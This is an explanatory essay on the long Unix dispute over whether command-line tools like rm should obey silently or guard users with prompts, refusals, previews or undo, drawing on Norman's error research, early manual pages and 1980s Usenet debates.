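# Should command-line tools trust their users or protect them? The Unix argument, from early rm to AI agents

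## What does it mean for a tool to trust its user?

Unix is a family of operating systems that began at AT&T's Bell Laboratories around 1970; Linux and macOS belong to it by design or descent. People run a Unix system largely by typing commands, each of which starts a program called a command-line tool. By tradition these tools act at once and print nothing when they succeed, even if the command has just deleted a year's work. Since the early 1980s critics have asked for tools that check first, while defenders have answered that such checks get in the way of competent people. Only some tools have changed. AI agents, meaning language models that run commands in a loop to finish a task, now type many of these commands too, and it is unclear whether a default that suited people also suits agents.

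A tool "trusts" its user only in a loose sense, because the trust is its programmers'. They decide what happens when a command would destroy data and the operator (the person, script or AI agent issuing the command) has added no instruction to be careful.

### Shells, flags and defaults

The shell is the program that reads each line the user types. It splits the line into words at the spaces, runs the tool named by the first word, and passes it the rest. Words that begin with a hyphen are usually flags, which change what the tool does. The other words usually name the things to act on. So `rm notes.txt` removes a file, and `rm -v notes.txt` removes it and prints its name.

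Files sit in folders, called directories in Unix, and all the directories form one tree. The top of the tree is named `/`, so the path `/tmp/junk` means "start at the top, go into `tmp`, find `junk`". A path without the leading slash starts from the directory the operator is working in.

Command-line tools often run with nobody typing. A script is a file of commands that the shell runs one after another. A pipeline joins tools so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. For example, `ls | wc -l` lists the files in a directory and counts the lines of that list. If a tool in a script or pipeline asks a question, the question may reach no one, or the tool may take the next line of data as its answer.

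A default is what a tool does when the user doesn't specify otherwise. Users in a hurry type the shortest command that works, so whoever sets the default decides what most of them get.

### One stray space

The manual that GNU publishes (GNU is the project whose versions of the standard Unix tools run on most Linux systems) contains a small disaster:

`rm -rf / tmp/junk`

The operator wanted to delete one folder, `/tmp/junk`, but typed a space after the first slash and entered `rm -rf / tmp/junk`. The command now has two targets instead of one. The first is `/`, the whole tree, and the second is `tmp/junk`, which probably does not exist in the current directory. According to the documentation of GNU's *rm*, `-r` removes directories along with everything inside them; without it, `rm` leaves directories alone. The `-f` flag turns off all confirmation prompts and all error messages about files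 that do not exist. Normally `rm` would report that `tmp/junk` is missing, but even without `-f` that clue would come too late. If the operator has administrator's privileges, the command can remove every file on the system.

The person who writes a command may not be the owner, the person who bears the loss when the command destroys something. The documentation for ShellCheck, a program that checks shell scripts for likely errors before they run, includes this line from the Bumblebee graphics driver for Linux: `rm -rf /usr /lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg`. The programmer meant to type a single path beginning `/usr/lib`, but the extra space makes the command delete `/usr`, where a Linux system keeps most of its installed programs. In May 2011, a user reported in the thread *nvidia/nvidia systems* (2011) on the hybrid-graphics-linux mailing list that the installation had failed halfway and left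 a test partition with no `/usr` directory. The post does not trace the cause, but the missing directory is consistent with this error. The programmer lost nothing, and the owner had no chance to spot the error because a script issued the command.

### Five responses

When a line like this arrives, a tool can obey, ask, refuse, preview, or turn out not to offer the operation at all.

`chmod`, which changes who may read or write a file, obeys even when an operator applies it to the whole directory tree. The related commands `chown` and `chgrp` do the same.

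Asking means showing a confirmation prompt, which the operator usually answers with y or n. The `-i` flag makes `rm` ask about every file. The `-I` flag makes it ask once, if the command names more than three files or removes a directory with its contents. According to the GNU documentation, `rm` also asks without either flag before it removes a write-protected file, but only when its input comes from a terminal, where a person could plausibly answer. The `-f` flag turns off this prompt and cancels any `-i` earlier in the command.

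Refusing means the tool prints an error and stops unless the operator adds an override. GNU `rm` now refuses to delete `/` without `--no-preserve-root`, so the stray-space command fails on a current Linux system. Its maintainers added this protection decades after the tool first appeared. But it covers only `/` itself, not the directories below it, so the Bumblebee line would still delete `/usr` today.

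A preview, or dry run, lists what a command would do without changing anything. Google's guidelines for command-line tools describe a `--dry-run` flag that users should be able to add anywhere, confident that it is harmless. `rm` has no such flag. Its `-v` option prints each file's name immediately before removing it, so the user has no chance to decide whether to proceed.

The last possibility is to leave the dangerous operation out. The Unix tool `rmdir` removes only empty directories, and no flag makes it remove a non-empty one. `rm` also will not remove the current directory when it is named as `.`, and GNU documents no override. Unlike a refusal, this design has no override, so a user with a good reason for the operation must find another tool.

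A tool has a trusting default if it carries out a destructive command immediately unless the operator has requested a safeguard. It has a protective default if it asks for confirmation, refuses or shows a preview unless the operator has told it not to. A tool that leaves out the operation entirely has neither, because there is no default to change. Protective defaults add friction, meaning the extra time, attention and typing they require. "Destructive" here describes only commands that delete or overwrite data and cannot themselves reverse the loss. If `rm` moved files to a trash folder, as graphical systems do, an ordinary deletion would no longer be destructive, and much of the dispute would no longer matter.

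### Silence is a separate matter

People who praise or attack Unix tools tend to confuse silence, which means printing nothing on success, with obedience, which means carrying out a command without questioning it. The programmer Eric Raymond gave the silence rule its best-known form in *The Art of Unix Programming* (reproduced on Linuxtopia), where he wrote that a program with "nothing interesting or surprising to say" should "shut up". His rule is about output, so it doesn't justify deleting a whole directory tree on request, and a command to do so is arguably surprising enough to warrant a message.

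Obedience and silence do not always go together in a tool. `make`, which builds software by running a list of commands, prints each command and then executes it without question. The Automake manual, in a section titled *Make is verbose by default*, criticizes this as a violation of the rule of silence. GNU's `rm` prints nothing after an ordinary deletion, but it refuses to delete `/`.

Silence still has some bearing on accidents. The psychologist Donald Norman argued in *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) that people catch their own errors only if they get feedback that differs from what they expected. `rm` prints nothing whether it deletes the right folder or the wrong one. If it listed files as it deleted them, unfamiliar names would at least give an alert operator a reason to interrupt the command and save whatever remained. But according to the Automake manual, the routine lines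 `make` prints can bury the warnings that matter. A tool that always prints output may therefore be no more informative than a silent one.

### Slips and mistakes

Which response helps depends on the kind of error the operator made. Norman's *Errors in Human Performance* (1980) distinguishes mistakes, which are errors in forming an intention, from slips, which are errors in carrying it out. His *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983) defines a slip as a case where the intention was proper but the results did not match it.

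The stray space is a slip because the operator intended the right command but mistyped it. Typing `crontab -r` instead of `crontab -e` is another. The `-e` option opens the operator's list of scheduled jobs for editing, while `-r` deletes the list, and the two letters are next to each other on the keyboard.

An operator makes a mistake, for example, when they type `dropdb orders` to delete a database named `orders` from a test server, but the terminal is connected to the production server that customers use. They typed the command correctly, and their error was in believing they were connected to the test server.

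Confirmation prompts are probably better at catching slips than mistakes. Norman (2013), in *The Design of Everyday Things*, gives a close parallel with windows on a screen. Someone who means to type a capital W, but hits the wrong modifier key and triggers the command to close a window, is surprised by the prompt and notices the slip. Someone who means to close a window, but has the wrong one active, expects the prompt and accepts it without reading. Norman concludes that warnings are "surprisingly ineffective against mistakes". He reasons from personal examples and gives no measured rate, but the mechanism is plausible and also applies to the operator at the production server, who expects to confirm a deletion and does so.

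The parallel also shows that a prompt can fail to catch a slip. An operator who deletes folders all day may expect a question about deletion, so a prompt that reads only "remove directory?" contains nothing unexpected. Norman attributes this to people attending to the action and not to its object, and the suggested remedy is to display both prominently. For the stray space, a useful prompt would show a lone `/` where the operator expects `/tmp/junk`.

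The other responses also work for some errors and not others. A refusal works against slips that leave a recognisable trace in the command, such as a bare `/`, but `dropdb orders` has no such trace. A preview would expose the stray space because the list would fill with system files. For the database, it might list exactly the tables the operator expected, and it could even do harm. Norman observes that when people carry out a wrong plan correctly, checking their actions can make them more confident in it.

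To guard against mistakes, a tool needs facts beyond the typed command. Norman's "sensibility checks" use such facts. A bank's system could compare a transfer with the customer's usual amounts and question a sudden transfer of a million dollars. Similarly, a database tool could report that `orders` had received new records within the last minute, which would be odd for a test copy. Being able to undo the command helps with both kinds of error, since it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the error before the command runs.

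The distinction between slips and mistakes complicates the idea that experts don't need protection. Norman suspected in 1980 that greater skill makes slips more likely. The 2013 book states as fact that experts are more prone to slips, because they act automatically and pay less attention to each step, while novices are more prone to mistakes. The evidence is weaker than this wording suggests. The 1981 article classified slips using roughly 1,000 incidents, about 200 of them from Norman's own collection, but a classification cannot show how often experts slip compared with beginners. Still, if the pattern holds even roughly, an expert's knowledge is a good reason to drop protections against mistakes, but not those against slips.

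### Who does the extra work?

In 1988 the Soviet Union lost its Mars probe Phobos 1 after a ground controller left one letter out of a series of commands. The omission triggered a test sequence intended only for the ground, and the spacecraft went into a tumble from which it never recovered. Norman blamed the design of the command language, though he was relying on a report in the magazine *Science* and conceded that such press accounts are unreliable. He argued that engineers know electrical noise corrupts signals and build in codes to detect the corruption, and that they should design for human error in the same way because it is just as predictable.

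The analogy is strong for Phobos, where presumably nobody would have wanted to run the test sequence in flight, but weaker for `rm`. An error-detecting code works because a corrupted message looks different from a valid one, whereas a destructive command that one operator types by mistake may be exactly what another intends. ShellCheck warns about `rm -rf /usr`, but some people build a miniature system inside a folder and do want to delete that directory, so ShellCheck's page explains how to turn the warning off. A tool that has only the text of the command cannot distinguish these people from the author of the Bumblebee script, so any default that suits one will be worse for the other.

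GNU's tools differ in which users must do extra work. `rm`, `chmod`, `chown` and `chgrp` all accept `--preserve-root` and `--no-preserve-root`, but only `rm` applies the protective flag by default. The rare person who wants to erase everything with `rm` must therefore type an extra flag, while a careful person using `chmod` must type one to be protected, or put it in a shell shortcut beforehand. GNU attributes the trusting default to tradition and to POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, even though it calls the commands that have it "arguably more dangerous" on the whole tree, because they work faster and damage more files before anyone can interrupt them. The dispute over Unix tools is about whether the extra work should fall on the operator who wants protection or on the one who does not, a choice repeated across hundreds of commands.

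## Why were Unix tools built to be quiet and obedient?

The first Unix tools printed little because printing was slow and because anything they printed could end up in another program's data. They carried out commands without question mainly because their users were mostly programmers and because a prompt inside a script could itself do damage. Even so, `rm` was prompting users in some cases by January 1973, which the usual picture of early Unix leaves out.

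### Ten characters a second

In August 1981 Jerry Wall, who administered a Unix system at the University of Illinois, explained why Unix commands printed so little when something went wrong. His post is in *On the etymology of dsw* (1981), a thread from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

Wall began with the early users' terminals, Teletypes that printed on paper at 110 or 150 baud, or roughly ten to fifteen characters a second. If `rm` had printed a twelve-character line for each of fifty files, the slower machine would have taken a minute to print them. Wall wrote that users wanted neither the noise nor the delay. Some programmers kept output to a minimum. According to *DSW (I)* (1971), the manual page for an early deletion tool, the tool's only error message was a question mark.

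Messages could also spoil data. At first, a tool sent results and error messages through the same output channel, so in the pipeline `ls | wc -l` an error message from `ls` would have counted as one more file. Doug McIlroy, who had proposed pipes, recalls in *A Research UNIX Reader* that such messages had always caused trouble when users sent output to a file, and that the trouble became intolerable once pipes fed output straight into other programs.

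The solution was a second channel, standard error, which normally leads to the terminal even when the results go elsewhere. Steve Johnson, a Bell Labs programmer, traced it to an afternoon when several people sent documents to the typesetter (scj, 2013, *Graphic Systems C/A/T phototypesetter*). They ran the paper through a developing machine and got back one typeset line reporting that a file would not open. Ritchie added standard error a few days later.

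Wall's post adds that programmers long had no easy way to write error messages. The usual printing routine worked with only one channel at a time, so to keep a message out of the results, a programmer had to call the low-level write operation and count the characters by hand. Wall credited the standard input/output library with ending this in the Seventh Edition of 1979. (Bell Labs named versions of Unix after editions of the manual.) That date may be a little late, since *FD 2* (Losh, 2023) quotes Clem Cole pointing out that a library shipped with the previous edition already described a separate error file. But McIlroy remembers people putting up with mixed output throughout that earlier edition, so Wall is probably right about most of the commands in daily use.

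The last reason was that nobody was in charge. Users who needed a command wrote and named it themselves, and Wall noted that no project manager pressed them to make commands consistent or easy for novices. McIlroy gave a more favorable account, in which colleagues constantly pushed one another to smooth rough places and drop feeble programs. But those colleagues were experts too, and unlikely to want the error messages a beginner would need.

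Dennis Ritchie, who created Unix with Ken Thompson, answered Wall two days later. He advised taking the account of "history and motivations" with "a healthy dose of salt", though he granted that Wall's heart was in the right place. He corrected only a story about the tool `dsw` and did not say which motives he doubted. McIlroy's memoir independently supports the point about error output, and no one disputes the speed of a Teletype, so Ritchie's warning does little to weaken the main explanation.

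But that explains only why the tools were quiet. Even on a Teletype, one short question before `rm` deleted fifty files would have taken only a few seconds.

### Users who could shout across the room

At first, the few people who might have wanted such a question knew the system well. McIlroy, Pinson and Tague wrote in *UNIX Time-Sharing System* (1978) that Thompson and the colleagues who joined him wanted above all to make a place where "they themselves" could do programming research in comfort. In *The UNIX Time-sharing System* (1977), Ritchie likewise called Unix a pleasant environment for writing and using programs, but conceded that its interface was "terse to the point of being cryptic". According to McIlroy, for the first two years a newcomer had to work beside the originators to learn Unix.

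In that setting, people could protect one another by talking. Around 1970 and 1971, several users shared a machine whose hardware did not stop one person's program from overwriting the operating system. According to an anecdote in the mailing-list thread *hello, world*, programmers yelled "A.OUT?", the name Unix gives a freshly compiled program, before trying out a new program so that everyone else could save their work.

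The assumption that users were experts soon became outdated. By 1978 the Bell System alone ran more than 300 Unix systems, some of them supporting telephone operations, and outside organisations had licensed even more. Secretaries used the machine in Wall's department. Wall reported that they occasionally had problems with it but kept asking for a Unix system of their own.

Two features of the shell also favoured obedience. One was the way it handled scripts. McIlroy explains that the early shell read a script through the same input channel as the programs the script started. A program that asked a question would therefore have read the next line of the script as its answer. Suppose a script contained these two lines:

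`rm grammar.old`
`yacc grammar`

If `rm` had prompted for confirmation, it would have read `yacc grammar` as the reply. The reply begins with y, so `rm` would have deleted the file, and the shell would never have run `yacc`.

The other feature was the `*` character, which stands for any sequence of characters in a file name. The shell, not the tool, replaces `*` with the matching names, so `rm *` gives `rm` an ordinary list. Ritchie defended this design because programmers had to write the matching code only once and it worked the same way for every command. He noted that the deletion command accepts a sequence of names, "however generated", and deletes them all. As a result, `rm` gets no direct indication of whether someone typed forty names carefully or pressed a key too early. It can still count the names, and programmers at Illinois once changed it to ask for confirmation before large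 deletions.

### What `rm` asked in 1973

The `rm` of November 1971 was as quiet and obedient as Unix's reputation suggests. It had no flags and deleted read-only files without asking, although its developers already suspected that it should ask. They were familiar with the idea. In 1965, CTSS, the MIT system that Ritchie considered the model for much of Unix, had a deletion command that asked about read-only files.

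By 20 January 1973, the date on the manual page *RM(I)* (1973), `rm` had begun asking for confirmation before deleting a write-protected file. It printed the file's name and permissions, waited for a line of input, and deleted the file only if the line began with y. Deleting a file in Unix means removing its name from a directory, so the user needs permission to change the directory, but not the file. Without the confirmation step, someone could mark a file read-only and still lose it to a careless `rm`.

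The same page describes two ways to avoid the question. The `-f` flag suppressed it, and `rm` also skipped it when the input was "not a typewriter", meaning no terminal was attached. The page gives no reason for the second exemption, but the `yacc` example requires it, since a script at that time supplied the input itself.

By default, this `rm` already protected files marked as worth keeping, with an override and a rule for scripts. It still left all other files unprotected, and the new `-r` flag made this more dangerous because it emptied whole directories.

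Six years later, according to the *rm(1) v7 man page*, the Seventh Edition added `-i`, which asks whether to delete each file. It also forbade deleting `..`, the name for the directory one level up. Hidden files and directories have names that begin with a dot, so a user who wants to delete them all might type `rm -r .*`. That pattern also matches `..`, so the command would have gone on to delete files outside the user's own directory, which on a shared machine often belonged to other people. The ban was there "merely to avoid the antisocial consequences" of typing this by accident. The page lists no override, and `-f` suppresses only questions.

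### The tool that always asked

Unix also had `dsw`, which in 1971 went through a directory, printed each file's name and deleted the file only if the user typed y. Typewritten Software's *dsw(I)* (1972) shows that by March 1972 `dsw` repeated the question if the reply was unclear.

The name came from an older and stranger program, which Ritchie described in 1981 to correct Wall's version. On the PDP-7, the first computer to run Unix, the user set a number on the front-panel switches and ran `dsw`. It printed the name of the file at that position in the directory, then stopped, leaving behind a file called `core`. Running `core` deleted the named file. The user therefore saw the file's name before giving a separate command to delete it, though nobody seems to have planned this as a safety feature. Ritchie wrote that the program took two minutes to write and was meant to remove one file whose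 name contained a character outside the normal set.

Ritchie presented all this as a manual page, with a bugs section saying that `dsw` should have printed each name and asked for y or n, and that "better, it should be an option" of `rm`. He was joking with hindsight, not regretting that `rm` did not ask. He called the page a simulation of the one from 1970, and by 1981 `dsw` already did the first and `rm -i` the second. The stated use was also to delete files with untypable names, so the question served to pick out the right file, and protection against accidents was a by-product.

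### Redesign instead of questions

When accidents did worry the Bell Labs group, they often changed the command so the error was harder to make. `cp`, which copies files, and `mv`, which moves them, originally accepted a list of source-destination pairs. If a user left out one name, every later name shifted by one place and sources became destinations. "All too often," McIlroy writes, mistyped lists "clobbered precious files". By the manual's second edition, both tools accepted only one pair.

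Many early commands also took an input file followed by an output file. Users who assumed that such a command read two inputs lost the second file, because the command overwrote it with its results. McIlroy calls this "poor human engineering", and by the Seventh Edition the group had removed the syntax from most commands. These repairs added no prompts, but they took a convenience away from users who had typed their lists correctly.

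After the repairs, `cp` and `mv` could still overwrite a file if the user gave the wrong destination. The group made the repairs after people had lost files, so the users' expertise evidently had not made the tools safe.

### From habit to doctrine

The Unix philosophy turned practices that had begun partly as makeshift solutions into principles. Its earliest statement, the 1978 foreword by McIlroy and colleagues, stays close to engineering. It advises programmers to expect a tool's output to become the input of "another, as yet unknown, program", and so to keep extraneous information out of it. The same maxim ends with "Don't insist on interactive input." A tool that insists on an answer cannot work with an unknown program that cannot supply one. The wording still allows a tool to ask a question if it skips the question when nobody is there, as `rm` did.

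Mike Gancarz, who wrote two books on the Unix philosophy, based the case on the user instead. In a passage quoted in *The impact of the Linux philosophy*, he calls it a "radical concept" that Unix's creators assumed from the start that users were computer-literate, and concludes that the whole philosophy rests on the idea that "the user knows what he or she is doing". This is half right as history, because the creators did build for people like themselves, but they also made `rm` prompt those people about read-only files and took away the list of pairs. Computer-literate users also still make slips such as the stray space.

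Gancarz's other rule, to avoid captive user interfaces, holds up better. Finxter's *Captive User Interfaces* defines these as programs that make the user interact with them in a session before returning to the terminal. Gancarz's *Linux and the Unix Philosophy* has a chapter on them called "The Perils of Interactive Programs". A confirmation prompt is a small captive interface, since nothing else happens in that terminal until someone answers. The objection to such interfaces applies whenever a script runs the program, no matter how competent the user is.

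Eric Raymond's rule of silence has a similar history. *Basics of the Unix Philosophy*, a chapter of Raymond's 2003 book, traces the rule to the slow printing terminals of 1969 and acknowledges that this constraint is gone. Raymond keeps the rule because programs can more easily pick out what they need from sparse output and because human attention is scarce. On attention, the chapter quotes the programmer Ken Arnold, who says that important information is easy to find if everything on display is important.

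Raymond paired silence with a rule that programs should "fail noisily" when they must fail, and he never argued that they should obey unconditionally. He counted permanent deletion among Unix's design problems and accepted confirmation prompts where data might be lost, provided they were rare enough to come as a surprise. The first rule in *The Art of Unix Usability* (Raymond and Landley, 2004) is to allow users "the luxury of ignorance", which is hard to reconcile with Gancarz's assumption that the user always knows what he or she is doing.

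### Stupid things and clever things

The best-known defence of obedient tools is a saying attributed to Doug Gwyn, a programmer at the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory. According to the saying, Unix was not designed to stop people from doing stupid things, "because that would also stop you from doing clever things".

The saying's origin is poorly documented. That wording comes from the Usenet signature of Wolfgang Denk, preserved in the undated collection *USENET Signature Files*. A Linux guide's chapter *Errors, Mistakes, Bugs, and Other Unpleasantries* (1996) opens with a slightly different version, which has "keep" where Denk's signature has "stop" and calls such prevention a "policy". The quotation site WIST's *Quotations by* (2004) marks the saying "Attributed", while LINFO, a Linux reference site, lists the author as unknown and reports finding no information about Gwyn. None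 of these sources cites an original text.

Gwyn certainly held views of this kind. In *rm etc*, a Usenet post from November 1988, Gwyn (1988) complained that basic Unix tools tried to help based on a simplistic idea of how people would use them, "whereas they should just do what they're told". He wrote that confirmation prompts generally got in the way and belonged in environments for naive users, such as the Macintosh. The post makes the attribution plausible, but it is more moderate than the saying and better evidence of what Gwyn thought.

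Spelled out, the saying needs four steps:

1. A tool has only the command and the state of the machine to go on. It has no access to the operator's purpose.
2. Some commands are stupid when one person types them and clever when another does.
3. A tool that stops all the stupid commands will therefore stop some clever ones.
4. Losing those clever commands would be worse than suffering the accidents.

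It follows from these that tools should not try to stop stupid commands. The saying states only the third step, so readers have to supply the rest.

The first two steps are sound for many commands. Deleting `/usr`, for example, wrecks one person's system but only clears out another's test folder. But Gwyn himself gave a counterexample. He did not object to tools "balking at patently incorrect usage", such as `cp a a`, where `a` is an ordinary file. Copying a file onto itself achieves nothing, so refusing to do it harms nobody. He would have been annoyed, though, if `cp /dev/tty32 /dev/tty32` balked. Unix treats a terminal as a kind of file, so that command reads what someone types at terminal 32 and writes it back to the same terminal, which could be a useful test. Although the two commands have the same form, `cp` can distinguish them by checking what kind of file the name refers to. So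 a tool can stop some stupid commands without stopping any clever ones, and the third step supports a ban on crude checks but not on all checks.

The word "stop" is a bigger problem. A prompt or refusal with an override does not stop clever users, who can add a flag and carry on. `rm -f` allowed this in 1973, well before anyone is known to have quoted the saying. When a tool has an override, the saying can only mean that the extra typing and interruptions add up to more harm than the accidents they prevent. That may be true for a given tool, but it needs supporting figures, which the saying doesn't include.

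Defenders of obedient tools reasonably reply that an override helps only people who know they need it, and many of the clever things done in Unix are scripts that run unattended. If a tool adds a new prompt, older scripts lack the flag that turns it off and may break.

The 1973 `rm` handled this difficulty by prompting only when a terminal was attached, but this became less effective in 1979, when the Seventh Edition's new shell stopped giving programs the script as their standard input. A script started from a terminal could now pass that terminal on to `rm`, which would prompt at a write-protected file and hold up the script until someone answered. Programmers who want a script to run unattended therefore have good reason to write `rm -f` every time, as the Bumblebee programmer did in the line that deleted `/usr`. When no terminal is attached, `rm` skips the prompt, which keeps the script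 working but gives its owner no protection.

The reply is much weaker against refusals. The ban on deleting `..` works the same whether or not anyone is there to answer, and it can break only a script that tries to delete `..`. Anyone who wants to remove the parent directory can still give its full name. The reply also doesn't rule out Gwyn's own proposal to keep prompts out of the basic tools and put them in a separate environment for people who want them. Scripts would then run without prompts, but an expert who typed `rm` directly and hit the space bar by accident wouldn't get a prompt either.

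## What did the critics object to, and how did Unix's defenders reply?

The first critics of Unix complained mainly about cryptic and inconsistent commands, and later ones about irreversible deletions. The defenders' best reply was that the basic tools should stay simple and powerful so that programmers could build safer ones on top of them. Programmers did build them, but each site made its own, and some contradicted one another.

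### Norman's article

In August 1981 programmers on unix-wizards, a mailing list for Unix experts, were arguing about "The Truth about Unix", a paper by Donald Norman, the psychologist who studied slips. Norman later recalled, in a foreword to *The UNIX-HATERS Handbook* (Garfinkel, Weise and Strassmann, 1994), that someone had "swiped" the paper from his computer and broadcast it over the network that joined Unix sites. He got more than thirty single-spaced pages of taunts in reply, and had to defend himself before an overfilled auditorium at Bell Labs. *Datamation*, a magazine for data-processing professionals, printed the paper that November as "The Trouble with Unix: The User Interface is Horrid".

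Nowicki (1981), in *Misunderstanding about Unix*, listed what Norman wanted (consistency, simple models and mnemonic aids) and called it "Motherhood", meaning that nobody could reasonably oppose it. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, which UNIX Review reprinted, Dennis Ritchie conceded the "frequent surface inconsistency" that Norman had described, but maintained that Unix was still a simple, coherent system.

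None of those three demands mentions deletion, but Norman's work on error connects them to it. Two years later, in *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, he asked designers to make slips both rarer and less damaging. Consistent commands make slips rarer. Someone who has learned from `rm` that `-r` means "include everything inside" will guess wrong about `crontab -r`. Limiting the damage calls for something like an undo command, and most of the later argument was about that.

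Some early replies were insults. In *Reply to 'The Truth about UNIX'*, clyde (1981) granted Norman "some cogent points" but called him brain-damaged from using the systems of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which held their users' hands. Another programmer, Stephen Wolff, said that Unix, like old age, is not for sissies. Jones (1981), in *Hacker Conceit and Unix*, objected that such putdowns "do not answer anything". Jones wrote that Unix was heading for "well-deserved oblivion" if its programmers really believed they were doing people who hadn't read the source code a favor by letting them use it. In 1994, Norman noted with regret that this forecast had been wrong.

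*Datamation* also printed a rebuttal by Mike Lesk of Bell Labs. Gwyn (1981) announced both pieces to the list in *Important article about UNIX*. Although he defended obedient tools, he said that some of Norman's criticisms offered "food for thought". Little of Lesk's argument survives in later accounts. In *A Paper by dmr in 1984*, Cole (2020) recalls Lesk arguing that people new to computers do not find Unix strange. Cole agrees, and compares Norman to a duckling that has imprinted on the first system it met.

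This is a fair answer to complaints about names, since `ls` is no odder than `dir` to someone who has seen neither. It doesn't answer complaints about deletion, because a beginner with no expectations still loses the file, and getting used to `rm` doesn't recover it.

### Safety as an upper layer

Bill Nowicki, who posted from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, gave the strongest reply. Nowicki argued that every level of a computer system has a user interface, which consists of the operations it offers to the level above. The ones and zeros at the bottom are "not very mnemonic" either, yet nobody concludes that people cannot communicate with computers, and people do so through the higher levels.

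Nowicki placed the Unix tools low in this stack. He said their motto was "make the primitives simple but powerful", rather than "let the user beware" (presumably Norman's phrase). Primitives are basic operations from which programmers build others, and making them simple but powerful would let as much as possible happen higher up. A level that suits a systems programmer will not suit a casual user, who should have a different one. On this view, Norman had criticized how people used Unix rather than Unix itself.

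Nowicki wrote that Unix, unlike almost every other system, allowed users to replace or wrap its primitives. This had enabled two Stanford students to write a new Unix command interpreter, modelled on that of DEC's TOPS-20. It completed half-typed commands, offered help when the user typed a question mark, and kept numbered backup versions of files. It also split deletion into three commands: delete, which took a file out of use, undelete, which brought it back, and expunge, which erased it for good.

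The argument depends on the fact that a programmer can easily add a confirmation prompt to a tool that deletes at once, but cannot easily remove one from a tool that always requires confirmation. This is a good reason not to make prompts compulsory, but a much weaker reason to reject a protective default with an override, because a program built on top of the tool can supply the override.

It is also unclear whether `rm` is the primitive. It is an ordinary program that removes a name from a directory by calling `unlink`, an operation in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Someone could accept everything Nowicki said about primitives, leave `unlink` alone, and still want safeguards in `rm`. Adding them is difficult because thousands of scripts call `rm` as if it were a primitive.

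### Every site its own `del`

In the same post, Nowicki admitted the main weakness. AT&T's subsidiary Western Electric distributed Unix without the humane upper layer, so users had to write it themselves, and "every wheel gets reinvented many times". Groups such as Berkeley and Usenix, an association of Unix users, were trying to help, but progress was "very slow".

The list soon supplied examples. In September 1981 a system programmer at MIT, BH (1981), reported that users there had long wanted a "safer rm", and suggested having the shell pass each program a copy of the line as typed, so that `rm` could see whether someone had typed `*`. Others offered designs of their own:

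- A Berkeley user, jmrubin (1981), in *rm and shell metacharacters*, proposed that `rm` rename `file` to `#file`, with a clean-out at logout or at intervals.
- At a scientific research facility, according to woods (1981), in *rm problem*, the systems programmer had written a script called `del`, which asked about each file before removing it. Everyone except the hackers was supposed to use it instead of `rm`.
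- An administrator, in *Production UNIX* (1981), was changing `rm` to rename files so that they dropped out of sight until after the daily backup. A new command for confident users would delete files immediately and for good. Its name was also `del`.

A scientist who had learned at the research facility that `del` always asks first could have moved to the administrator's site, typed `del *`, and lost everything in the directory without being asked to confirm. Reinvention therefore took up programmers' time and also left users with habits that were dangerous at other sites.

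Adding protection above the kernel also made deletion take more work. *More on safer rm* (Watt, 1981) describes a way to make deletion recoverable without adding prompts. It used two routines, `ndremove` and `ndcreate`, that programs could call exactly as they called the kernel's own operations. `ndremove` renamed a file to a backup version, and `ndcreate` did the same to any existing file before creating its replacement. Each file could have up to 14 backups. A binary search found the next free version in at most four checks, and the renaming took two more operations, so an ordinary deletion needed about six requests to the kernel instead of one.

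That was acceptable, but Watt named a dozen existing programs to modify, plus two new ones, `retrieve` and `purge`. `rm`, `cp` and `mv` had to call the new routines. `ls`, `du`, `find`, the shells and the archiving tools had to ignore the backups, or old versions would appear in every listing and every `*` expansion. Changing `ls` had taken less than twenty minutes, so Watt thought the whole job reasonable. The design supports Nowicki's claim that users could rebuild Unix's file operations, but it also shows that safe deletion can't simply be added on top, because any program that someone forgot to change would still destroy files.

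Phil Agre described this problem in a 1990 message that Garfinkel and colleagues reprint. On Agre's system, `rm` renamed files and an `undelete` command restored them, which had made Agre "somewhat incautious". But the delete command in the text editor Emacs bypassed this scheme and erased files permanently, so Agre had to remember which deletions could be undone. Partial protection can leave users worse off than none if it also makes them less careful where they aren't protected.

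### "Give me measures"

Nobody in this dispute had collected data. BH reported what users wanted, and the *Production UNIX* administrator called restoring files "a pain", but neither said how many files were lost or hours spent. In January 1982 Ned Horvath, who worked with experimental psychologists on systems for the telephone company, asked the list to behave like scientists instead of evangelists. Posting as ech (1982), in *Reply to UNIX Objections*, Horvath complained that real experiments, with real subjects and real statistics, had very little to do with "broadsides like the now-infamous Norman article", and said critics should state what they wanted and supply measures.

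The next day, wm (1982), a user at the University of North Carolina, replied in *UNIX objections*, wanting something like DX10, a Texas Instruments system. Its menus listed every option of a command with the default already filled in, and experienced users could skip them by typing the command's name and a period. wm also answered Nowicki's argument from the previous August, saying that one could not just write a new shell like this for Unix because each command interpreted its own options. Someone would have to rewrite every command, and many sites did not have the source code.

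This objection is strong for menus but weaker for deletion. The `del` script at the research facility didn't need any source code, because it only showed a prompt and then called `rm -f`. Watt's more thorough scheme needed the source of a dozen programs, so a site without it could have added the prompt but not the ability to undo deletions.

Horvath's follow-up, *Reply to WHAT I WANT (Bartels)* (ech, 1982), was more conciliatory. Horvath accepted that Unix was inhospitable to many people and argued that no interface serves everybody. The first step was to define the class of people one wished to serve better, and the second was to propose a way to measure success. If someone thought interfaces were purely a matter of taste, Horvath wrote, the argument was religious and should end.

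The demand was reasonable, but it applied as much to the defenders as to Norman, because they had not tested their own claim that protection would get in experts' way. Horvath also observed that Unix was flexible enough for the necessary experiments. A site could have given half its users the ordinary `rm` and half a recoverable one, then compared how many requests to restore lost files each group made.

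### The haters' case on deletion

*The UNIX-HATERS Handbook* grew out of a mailing list that Michael Travers, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, started in 1987, when the lab was retiring the machines he preferred and moving him to Unix. The book is a polemic, and most of it has nothing to do with lost files. Its section on accidents, however, goes beyond complaint and gives four reasons why Unix loses them:

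1. Unix keeps no earlier versions of a file, so saving a new version destroys the old one.
2. Many programs do not check that their output reached the disk before they delete their input.
3. Because the shell expands `*`, `rm` cannot question the pattern, as even DOS, the system on early IBM personal computers, did with `del *.*`.
4. Unix has no undelete command.

The comparison with other systems is the strongest part of the critics' case. The editors write that most other systems deleted a file in two steps, first moving its entry to a special directory of deleted files and then purging it to free the disk space. Tenex, the forerunner of TOPS-20, worked this way in 1974, and in 1984 the Macintosh separated putting a file in the trash from emptying the trash. So when Unix spread in the 1980s, its developers already had a tested alternative to both asking for confirmation and deleting files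 immediately.

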